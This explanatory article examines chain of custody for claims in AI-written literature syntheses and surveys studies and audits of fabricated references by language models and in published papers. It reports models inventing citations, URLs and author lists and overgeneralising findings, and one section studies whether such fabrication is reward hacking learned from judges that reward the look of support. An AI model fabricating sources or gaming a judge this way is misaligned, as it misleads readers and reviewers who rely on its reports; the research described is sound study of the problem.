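# Chain of custody for claims in AI-assisted scientific literature synthesis

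## What a chain of custody means for a scientific claim

In criminal law, a chain of custody is the record that follows a piece of evidence from the crime scene to the courtroom. Science needs a similar record because a literature synthesis (any text that combines the findings of several papers) makes claims that rest on evidence its readers never see. Hospital staff, statisticians, authors and reviewers stand between that evidence and the reader, and so, increasingly, do AI systems that search for papers, read them and write the summary. The evidential path of a claim is the series of steps from the claim back through its sources to the original data. A chain of custody for a claim records every hand-off along that path: who or what acted, when, on what, and what changed.

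### The forensic record

The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), written by a panel of 22 evidence specialists for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a chain of custody as a chronological record of an item's transfer, handling and storage from collection to final return or disposal. At a minimum, the record covers what the item is; who collected, received and moved it; when each of these events happened, including any opening of the packaging; where it was kept; and why someone was holding it. Laboratories often cut a sample from a larger item, such as a swatch of blood-soaked cloth for DNA work, and the record has to include that step because a fault in the parent item's chain can also make the sample useless in court.

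StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives an example of a chain of custody. Steve, an investigating officer, picks up a blood-stained iron rod at a murder scene, packs it and hands it to Jack, a forensic analyst. Jack takes blood and fingerprints from the rod and passes everything to Tom, a clerk, who locks it away and logs everyone who has access. If the prosecution cannot show who had the rod at some point, the defence may ask the court to throw the evidence out.

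American courts are usually more lenient. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) repeated the rule that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility. Under either approach, a gap leaves the prosecution unable to rule out tampering, though it doesn't prove that tampering occurred. A jury may therefore trust the exhibit less.

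### Where the comparison breaks

According to a federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw, a legal database, the government must show that an exhibit is in substantially the same condition as it was at the time of the crime.

Scientific findings are meant to be transformed as they pass from trials to reviews. Suppose an AI-written review says, "Drug D lowers 90-day mortality by 15%," and cites a meta-analysis, a study that statistically pools the results of earlier studies, in this case twelve trials. To produce that sentence, someone had to count deaths, turn the counts into ratios, and pool the ratios, and then a person or an AI had to put the pooled ratio into words. Each step rightly discarded most of the information it received. A log of who held which paper on which date would record none of this. A chain of custody for a claim therefore has to record not only who held it, but also what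 came into each step, what was done to it, and what came out.

In *Melendez-Diaz*, the prosecution relied on sworn certificates that reported the analysis of bags of white powder in one line, "The substance was found to contain: Cocaine." At trial the defendant did not know which tests the analysts had run, whether those tests were routine, or whether interpreting the results took judgement. The Court held that the analysts had to testify in person. It also noted that court clerks had historically been allowed to certify that a copy matched the record in their office, but not what the record showed. An AI synthesis constantly moves from copying sources to interpreting them. A reader can check a copied title against the original, but checking an interpretation such as "lowers mortality by 15%" requires knowing how the writer reached it.

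Forensic practice seems weakest at recording reasons. In the survey of 1,443 evidence handlers behind the NIST report, 96% said their organisation documents an item's movements, but only 66% said it documents the reason for them. In a synthesis the reasons matter most, such as why one paper was chosen over another or why one number was taken from a table of forty.

### How an AI system writes a synthesis

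A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nothing in this training restricts a model to statements that are true, or even to statements that appeared in its source material. A model that answers a question about Drug D from memory alone leaves no path from its answer back to a source.

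Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes its answer from them. OpenScholar, a system from the research institute Ai2, does this with a large collection of open-access papers, re-ranking what it finds and checking its own draft. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents it as an answer to general-purpose systems that cite irrelevant work or invent sources. OpenScholar's developers still say that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis, according to a Nature Asia press release (2026).

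Deep research agents go further by planning their own searches, reading many sources and writing a cited report with little human help. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes this as a loop of plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the tools to three actions: search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch, which returns the text of a page; and stop. An agent can therefore cite a page after seeing only its snippet. Many systems also split the work among several models. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which reader agents pull snippets from documents, an aggregator condenses the snippets into mini-reports, and a writer composes the answer from the mini-reports, two condensations away from the paper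 it cites.

The system first breaks the research question into search queries, and part of the question can be lost in this step. "Does Drug D reduce deaths within 90 days in intensive care?" may become a search for "Drug D mortality", which also returns trials that counted deaths at 28 days. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced about 78% of failed runs to the exploration stage, before the agent had settled on a reliable direction. The share differed on other tests, and finding facts is only a rough stand-in for reviewing a literature.

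*ARISMA*, a guideline for AI-assisted reviews (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), cites a search model trained on 10,346 queries from a register of planned systematic reviews (reviews that follow a stated method for finding, selecting and appraising studies). The median sensitivity of its searches, the share of relevant studies they found, was 85%. At that rate, a search for Drug D's twelve trials would miss about two.

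Selection comes next, and models can do it well. In an opioid policy review that Moghaddam and Alipour describe, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 records, and the validation estimated a false-exclusion rate of zero, with an upper bound of 5%. Exclusions are a problem for custody, though, because they don't appear in the finished text. Unless the system keeps a list of them with reasons, nobody can tell whether it rejected a paper or never found it.

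Extraction turns a paper into a few data points. In an early test that Moghaddam and Alipour cite, GPT-4 was around 80% accurate overall. In a later test on randomised trials, some models read group sizes very well, did only moderately on event counts, and got means and standard deviations right as little as 24% to 56% of the time. The Drug D figure is calculated from deaths per group, which are event counts. Newer models may well do better, but this uneven accuracy is a good reason for the guideline's rule that a human check every number that enters a pooled estimate against the source.

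The system then rewords what it has extracted. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which model-written science summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalisations. Suppose the meta-analysis of Drug D reports a risk ratio of 0.85 for 90-day mortality in adults in intensive care, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.98. A summary stating that the drug "lowers 90-day mortality by 15%" omits the patient population, the confidence interval and what the 15% is a percentage of. If 20 in 100 patients die without the drug, a risk ratio of 0.85 means that 17 die with it. That is three fewer deaths per hundred patients, but a hurried reader might think it is fifteen.

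Errors also arise when a system combines sources and writes the report. Yu and colleagues ran two open deep research frameworks on 100 tasks each and used GPT-5 to look for errors in the runs. It flagged neglected contradictions or over-reliance on one source in 10 runs of one framework and 23 of the other. It flagged content with weak or no grounding in the sources in 25 and 80 runs respectively, typically where the report needed information that the search had not found. These counts depend on GPT-5's judgement, and the two frameworks ran on different models, so differences in framework design alone may not explain the gap.

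Citation is the last step. In the architecture that *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) presents as typical, a separate review agent receives the findings after the research loop ends and ensures that every claim has a source. This is late in the process to check sources. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence trace as the writer, so they check whether the report is internally consistent and miss errors made earlier in the process.

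### The hand-offs behind one sentence

The AI system enters the story of Drug D rather late. The whole path, from the patients to the printed sentence, looks something like this:

| Hand-off | Who or what acts | What comes out | What may drop out or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital staff | Each patient's status at day 90 | Patients whom staff lose track of |
| 2 | Twelve trial teams | Twelve articles with deaths per group | Individual patients, unreported outcomes |
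| 3 | Meta-analysts, searching and selecting | A list of twelve trials | Unpublished or overlooked trials |
| 4 | Meta-analysts, extracting and pooling | Risk ratio 0.85 (0.74 to 0.98) | Differences between the trials |
| 5 | Search engine | A snippet of the abstract | Interval, patients, methods |
| 6 | AI reader | A note: "15% lower mortality" | The word "relative" |
| 7 | AI aggregator | One line in a mini-report | Sources that disagree |
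| 8 | AI writer | "Drug D lowers 90-day mortality by 15%" | Any remaining doubt |
| 9 | AI citation step | A reference to the meta-analysis | The twelve trials behind it |

Suppose that some time after hand-off 4, a journal retracts one of the twelve trials, issuing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. The notice appears on the trial's own page, but the meta-analysis and everything downstream of it still give 0.85.

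Moghaddam and Alipour consulted 21 researchers and information specialists, who asked for a clearer "chain of evidence custody" showing where AI had touched records and outputs. In response, they built their guideline in layers that build on each other. Separate layers record how the team merged duplicate records, what the model recommended in screening and where humans overrode it, which extracted fields the AI filled in, and whether the prose came from verified tables. The layers begin when a paper enters the review, so they don't cover hand-offs 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 when the review relies on somebody else's meta-analysis.

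The guideline is also stricter than the courts. It bars any synthesised sentence that nobody can trace to a verified field, a coding decision or a confirmed analysis, whereas a judge would normally admit an exhibit with a gap in its chain of custody and let the jury give it less weight. The strict rule makes sense for a review that will determine treatment. For background reading, it may be enough to show the gap so that readers can trust the claim less.

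### Custody is not truth

A claim can be false even when its custody record is flawless. The *Melendez-Diaz* opinion mentions documented cases of "drylabbing", in which forensic analysts reported results of tests they had never performed. The bag of powder in such a case may have a perfect chain of custody. Similarly, if the retracted trial of Drug D contained invented patients, the sentence could be wrong even if every hand-off after the second was exact.

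A claim can also be correct without a chain of custody, as when a language model writes "Drug D lowers 90-day mortality by 15%" from memory and happens to be right. Agents that search can have a similar problem. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs of deep research agents on general web questions, using 2025 models, and had experts mark the steps that introduced or relied on an unsupported or mistaken judgement. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one such step, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound. Often an agent commits to a claim early without evidence, and later steps treat it as settled.

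Reproducibility and replicability are also distinct from chain of custody. A result is reproducible if the same data and method produce it again, and replicable if new data also produce it. A good custody record makes reproduction easier because it shows which data and method to use, but it doesn't affect whether a thirteenth trial of Drug D would find any benefit.

A citation provides much less than a chain of custody, because it links a sentence to a document and omits every step between them. King observes that a system may retrieve a relevant paper and misrepresent its conclusion, or cite a review where the reader needs the primary evidence. A fuller technical log does not necessarily help. Rasheed and colleagues argue that W3C PROV, a web standard for recording how a system produced an output, and similar agent logs capture actions without showing which evidence supports which claim.

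A chain of custody is still useful because it gives readers a way to test a claim, even though it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. The Supreme Court majority in *Melendez-Diaz* made a similar distinction about the right to confront witnesses, quoting an earlier ruling that called it "a procedural rather than a substantive guarantee". A reader who doubts the Drug D sentence can use the custody record to find the hand-off where any error entered. Without the record, the reader has to trust the sentence or redo the review.

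Testing the sentence comes down to five questions. The first takes a database lookup; the last may take another trial.

1. Does the source exist? Someone should be able to find the meta-analysis under the title, authors and journal in the reference.
2. Does the source support the claim? A reader who accepts the passage reporting 0.85 should have to accept the sentence as worded, including what "15%" will mean to a stranger.
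3. Does the path reach the original evidence? It should run on from the meta-analysis to the twelve trials, and from the trials to their patient data.
4. Is the source still valid? The meta-analysis counts a trial that its journal has since retracted, and eleven trials may give a different figure.
5. Would the result come out again, from the same data and in new patients?

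## Does the source exist? Fabricated references in what models write

Looking up one reference is usually easy, but measuring how often AI systems get references wrong is harder, because a reference can be wrong in several ways and researchers don't all count the same errors.

An AI system writing about Drug D might cite a meta-analysis that does not exist, with a plausible title and team and a well-known journal. Such a paper is an invented work, and a reference to it is a fabricated reference. The system might instead cite a real meta-analysis with corrupted details, such as the wrong co-authors, year or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper). A reader can often still find the paper, but may credit the wrong people or open a different article.

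A link in a model's answer may fail because the page has gone offline or because the model invented the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, call a link non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They then look for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed, so they call the link stale. If it has no copy, they call the link hallucinated, because the page probably never existed. The archive has missed some real pages, so this method can label a stale link as hallucinated.

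An invented reference can also have a working DOI, so a working link doesn't prove that the cited work exists. The news site Tech.co reported on a Deakin University test in which ChatGPT supplied a DOI for more than 94% of the works it had invented. Of those DOIs, 64% led to real papers on unrelated topics, and the rest were invalid.

### One reference, four verdicts

Suppose a model gives the exact title and DOI of a real meta-analysis of Drug D, but lists the authors of a different paper and gets the year wrong. Researchers who measured fabrication in 2026 would score this reference in four different ways:

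- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, compare only titles, so they would count it as valid.
- Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, would count it as verifiable, because the title matches a real paper and the DOI leads there, but not as correct in every field.
- Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and requires 80. This reference scores 60, so it would count as hallucinated.
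- Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, forgives a wrong year but counts a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated, on the grounds that no such work exists.

These choices can greatly change a published rate. When Topaz and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could not find the paper named in 13.0% of its answers, and only 19.9% of its answers were correct in every field. Its failure rate could therefore be reported as 13% or 80%, depending on whether an error in any field counts as a failure. Refusals also affect the rate: Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in that test, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the prompts. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabricated.

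Database lookups also make mistakes. Naser used a language model with web search to recheck 75 references that the databases had not confirmed, and 8 turned out to be real. Naboulsi's database check agreed with a human's blind labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not tell works that don't exist from works that the databases don't cover. Federal court opinions, for example, are missing from academic indexes. Naboulsi therefore had a language model search the web for every reference that the databases had not confirmed.

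### Why models invent references

A model without a search tool writes references as it writes everything else, by predicting likely next words. Their rigid format makes references easy to imitate. Xu and colleagues describe models combining real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues into references that look authentic.

Topaz and colleagues found that among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the co-authors. This is probably because other papers repeat the first author's name every time they write "Smith et al.", while the co-authors' names seldom appear outside the full reference.

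Models recall famous papers better than obscure ones. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and all ten fabricated more when asked for recent ones. Naser also describes a test on mental health topics in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% of those on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. A model writing from memory is therefore more likely to fabricate references on a new drug with only a few little-known trials.

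Poor recall explains why a model lacks the right reference, but not why it supplies a wrong one instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Naboulsi summarises, trace this to how developers train and test models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing the right reference earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points on average. "I don't know" would then be the better answer unless the guess had more than a 50% chance of being right.

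Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers included any. Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication and that it isn't intrinsic to the models. This doesn't help someone writing a literature review, who has to ask for references.

### Is fabrication a form of reward hacking?

Fabricated references may be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at the thing it stands for. Developers train chat models partly on which answers a judge prefers, and an answer with references looks better supported than one without. A judge who never looks up the references will rate an invented one as highly as a real one. If models learn to fabricate this way, making them larger would not necessarily stop it.

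Naboulsi preregistered four experiments to test this idea, using 900 questions split evenly among US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct answer. The models came from three families with open weights, each at four stages of training. The first stage is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and later stages train it on preferences or rewards.

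Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure works, where the incentive to invent references is greatest. A model that merely can't recall a reference should behave much the same whether the work is obscure or doesn't exist. A model trained to make its claims look well supported might behave differently, because the honest answer differs in the two cases.

Fabrication rose with training. On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final ones. But it rose about as fast on well-known works, so the prediction failed, and it failed again after Naboulsi added three more models. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, which the reward-hacking account doesn't easily explain, because a model at that stage is copying examples and earns no reward.

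Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the share of answers from trained models that contained a fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Longer answers have room for more references, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. The rate was then about 45%, which means most of the rise came from asking for citations rather than from length.

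The same request lowered fabrication in the three original base models but raised it from 47.8% to 71.7% in a fourth that Naboulsi added later. Base models are also a weak comparison because they often ignore the request. One of them gave a reference in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its fully trained version.

Naboulsi then trained a simple automated judge on surface features of citations, such as how many an answer contained, but not on whether the works existed. The judge scored the fully trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. Such a judge would reward fabrication, but this result doesn't prove that the judges in real training did.

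Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has only learned to follow instructions will supply references on request whether it knows any or not, which could produce the same results. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it. The experiments also included no leading commercial model.

When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly, the share of answers containing any reference fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. In one small model, Naboulsi could often tell real references from fabricated ones using the model's internal activity, with a detector that scored 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a developer could flag doubtful references before a reader sees them, though it doesn't show that the model knows it is inventing them.

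### What the controlled tests found

The standard early measurement is by Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched for all 636 references. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Given the fabrication rates in the table below, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

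Three years later, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models. They were checking which of 50 widely cited findings about language models still held, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

| Test | Models | Task | What counts as fabricated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Write a short literature review | Work that searches of databases and websites did not find | 55% and 18% |
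| Xu and colleagues | 13 models | Give references in 40 areas of computer science | Title with no close match | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | 10 models | Give references in 4 fields | Low combined score for title, authors and year | 11% to 57% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, released 2023 to May 2026 | Supply one missing reference in a biomedical passage | Answer whose title matches no indexed paper | 10% to 98% |
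| Queen and Zou | Recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Same prompts as Walters and Wilder | Fabricated citation | Rare, though some models still do it |

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models for the missing reference in full, including an identifier. Each percentage in the range they report is the share of a model's answers whose title they could not find in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Answers with a real title but the wrong authors don't count towards it, and neither do refusals. The percentage also doesn't measure whether the cited paper supported the passage.

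### Why the rates disagree

The tests mostly disagree because they tested different models on different tasks, so their results can all be true.

Model size accounts for much of the spread. The 98.4% in the biomedical test is from Ministral 3B, a very small model. Whenever Topaz and colleagues tested several sizes from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. The figure was 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can infer little about the model they are using from a range that covers 26 models.

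Newer models usually fabricate references less often, but not always. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5, at 56.8% against 48.8%. In the biomedical test, models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for all models together. The newest models that Queen and Zou tested came out even later.

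Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding on fabricated citations as "expired", meaning that the fitted trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. A fifth of the original 55% is 11%, and individual models can still show a strong effect, so an expired finding isn't necessarily a solved problem. In a commentary on their work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models have fabrication rates at or approaching zero.

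The task matters as well. A model writing a short review of a broad topic can choose which papers to cite, and will tend to choose those it recalls best, while a model filling a gap in a particular biomedical passage has much less choice. The passages may also have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 were published with a fabricated reference, so there was no genuine original to recall. Any existing paper would have counted as real, but the model still had to know of one. Specialised subjects are harder in general. Naser cites work in economics in which GPT-3.5's references became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

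Xu et al. and Topaz et al. tested models without web search, so their figures apply to what models write from memory. A leading model from late 2026 will probably invent very few works when asked for an overview of a well-studied field, while a small model without search may invent most of the works it cites when asked for a specific obscure paper.

People who have to use a model without search can still filter its output. Naser found that when at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model gave the same reference in at least two runs of the same prompt, the reference was real 88.9% of the time. Both filters probably favour famous papers, so they could easily discard a little-known trial of Drug D that belongs in the review.

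### What retrieval changes

A system that searches before it writes can copy real links from its search results. Rao and colleagues tested whether such systems do this, using ten systems' answers to 100 research queries. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were hallucinated, and 5% to 18% did not resolve, for whatever reason. Most of the models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

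Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, and together they hallucinated 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight simpler systems with search. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per query and hallucinated 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report. OpenAI's gave about 41 and hallucinated 3.5%, or one or two per report. Most of the failed links in OpenAI's reports were stale, which suggests that the agent had found real pages that later went offline.

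Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent which synthesises in many steps may combine the URLs of pages it has retrieved into new ones that look right. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not check without access to the systems' internals. Four simpler OpenAI systems had no stale links, so every link that failed was hallucinated. This fits the idea that these systems sometimes wrote URLs without looking anything up.

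Links also failed more often in some fields than in others. On a separate set of expert questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine did not resolve, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that tests each link and checks the Wayback Machine. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. The model also has to act on the results, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

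Wrong details in references to real papers are harder to eliminate. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references, with web search on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones. The gap should have been much smaller if the models had been copying what they found, so they were probably relying on memory for some of the details.

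As a remedy, Rao and Callison-Burch tested taking the writing of references away from the model. Their tool, clibib, fetches a paper's official record from its identifier without using a language model. When the models revised their references against these records, the share that was entirely correct rose to 78.3%. Revision worked best as a separate step after the search, when it introduced errors into 0.8% of previously correct material, compared with 4.8% when search and revision were combined.

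Economists who had tested ChatGPT's references in 2023 reran their prompts in spring 2025 and found that models with web access still invented works. They reported the results in *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) on the blog Economist Writing Every Day.

A search can also turn up a reference that somebody else's model invented. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that Google Scholar creates a stub record when it can't match a reference to a document. An invented work can therefore gain a record and a growing citation count, and both people and AI systems may take it for real. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist.

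## Fabricated references in the published literature

Authors, reviewers and editors can all remove an invented reference before a paper is published. In 2026 two teams each examined about 2.5 million papers to see how many invented references remain. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but one team's rate for biomedical papers was nearly twenty times the other's.

Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and four colleagues produced the estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

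### Measuring the excess

Yin's team collected 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The preprint servers were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

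Software looked up each title in an index of scholarly works and matched 95.1% of them. Many of the others were not academic works or had titles that the software had misread. After the team removed non-academic sources with a language model and then improved title extraction, 1.54% remained unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of these.

Because databases miss some real works, Yin's team estimated the overall rate of fabricated references instead of judging each one. The share of titles with no database match had been roughly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as their method's normal error and attributed the later excess to language models. For example, if 1% of titles had been unmatched in 2022 and 1.39% in August 2025, the estimate would be 0.39%.

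That is in fact the estimate for arXiv in August 2025. The estimates for the other sources were 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central and 1.91% for SSRN. Together, these rates imply about 12,700 invented references that month, and the team reached 146,932 by assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total, so the 146,932 figure depends heavily on the source for which the two audits disagree.

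### Checking references one by one

Topaz told 林, a reporter for a Chinese business newspaper, that the idea for the audit came from a mistake (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). An AI chat tool had added an invented reference to a commentary. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but a journal editor caught it.

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes a check of references in the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references, the team could verify the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the main index of biomedical papers gives to each record. Their software compared each printed reference with the record behind its identifier and filtered out harmless differences, such as shortened titles. It then searched four databases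 for the remaining titles. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title, and as an ordinary error if the title existed but the identifier belonged to another paper. Human reviewers checked the results and put the system's precision, the share of its flags that were right, at 91%.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, when the audit ended. Most affected papers had only one or two, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports, but in one surgical paper 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fake. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. The higher rate in reviews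 matters for literature synthesis because later reviews and clinical guidelines often build on earlier reviews.

Language models may not be responsible for all of these fabricated references. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects. That looks like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts. The audit can't distinguish paper mills and deliberate fraud from careless use of a chatbot.

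### Why the two rates differ

"One in 277" is a share of papers, while "0.27%" is a share of references. In early 2026, Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, having checked about 39 references per paper. That is about 0.015% of the references checked, compared with the 0.27% that Yin's team estimated for August 2025.

| | Yin and colleagues | *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
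| PubMed Central papers | 10% sample, 2020 to August 2025 | Open-access part, January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References covered | All that look academic | The 77% with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as fabricated | The rise in the share of unmatched titles | Each title that fails every check |
| Baseline | Unmatched share before language models | None |
| Likeliest error | Counting real works that databases miss | Overlooking invented works |
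| Latest rate per reference | 0.27% | About 0.015% |

Much of the gap probably arises because the team checked only references with identifiers. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the condition as a DOI or a PubMed identifier, but either way the team skipped references that had none. A nonexistent work has no identifier of its own, so invented works should be more common among the 28.5 million references the team left out. If slightly over 1% of those were invented, that would be enough to close the gap. That rate is high, but lower than the one Yin's team found on SSRN.

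Software that wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand would raise about 97,000 false alarms in a collection of this size, so Topaz's team had to use strict filters. Strict filters also discard some fabricated references, and the team estimated precision but not recall (the share of all fabricated references that they caught).

Yin's estimate could be too high because it assumes that the share of real but unmatched works would have stayed the same without language models. If authors now cite more sources that databases don't cover, the excess includes real works. The team tried several variations of the method and got similar results. The method also misses some fabricated references, because it accepts any reference with a real title, even if the authors are invented.

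A smaller study suggests that the truth lies somewhere in between. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

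Those 65 are about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the rate in the *Lancet* audit for 2025. This is a minimum, since the software flagged a few hundred other publications that nobody checked by hand. Yin's 0.27% implies a much higher rate, about one invented reference for every seven biomedical papers. If affected papers had one or two each, as in the *Lancet* audit, they would make up roughly 9% of all papers. The *Nature* sample covered all subjects, so the comparison is rough, but the *Lancet* rate is almost certainly too low.

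### Conferences and single fields

Yin's team found higher rates of fabricated references in computer science and the social sciences than in most fields. In computer science, conference proceedings are often as important as journals. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited three conferences on language processing. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, and about half the affected papers came from a single event, EMNLP 2025.

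*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes real works with substantially wrong author lists. It examines the final versions of papers accepted at four leading conferences. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some award-winning papers also had them.

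*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) probably contains the most careful hand count, which covers research on computing education. The researchers started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. Software and manual coding narrowed these to 464 suspicious ones, which the researchers searched for by hand. Only 30 were fabricated, all in papers published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main symposium, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

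Thirteen of the 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 had a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. Both large audits look for titles that don't exist, so they would miss all 17. If other fields are similar, both audits' estimates omit more than half of all references with fabricated details.

The problem is also spread across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1. Removing a few heavily contaminated papers would therefore make little difference. Affected papers tended to come from smaller teams whose members had published less before.

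### From the draft to the database

Invented references can enter a draft when an AI tool formats citations. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a retracted *PNAS* commentary whose authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. They did not check the output, and most of the dozen or so references were untraceable.

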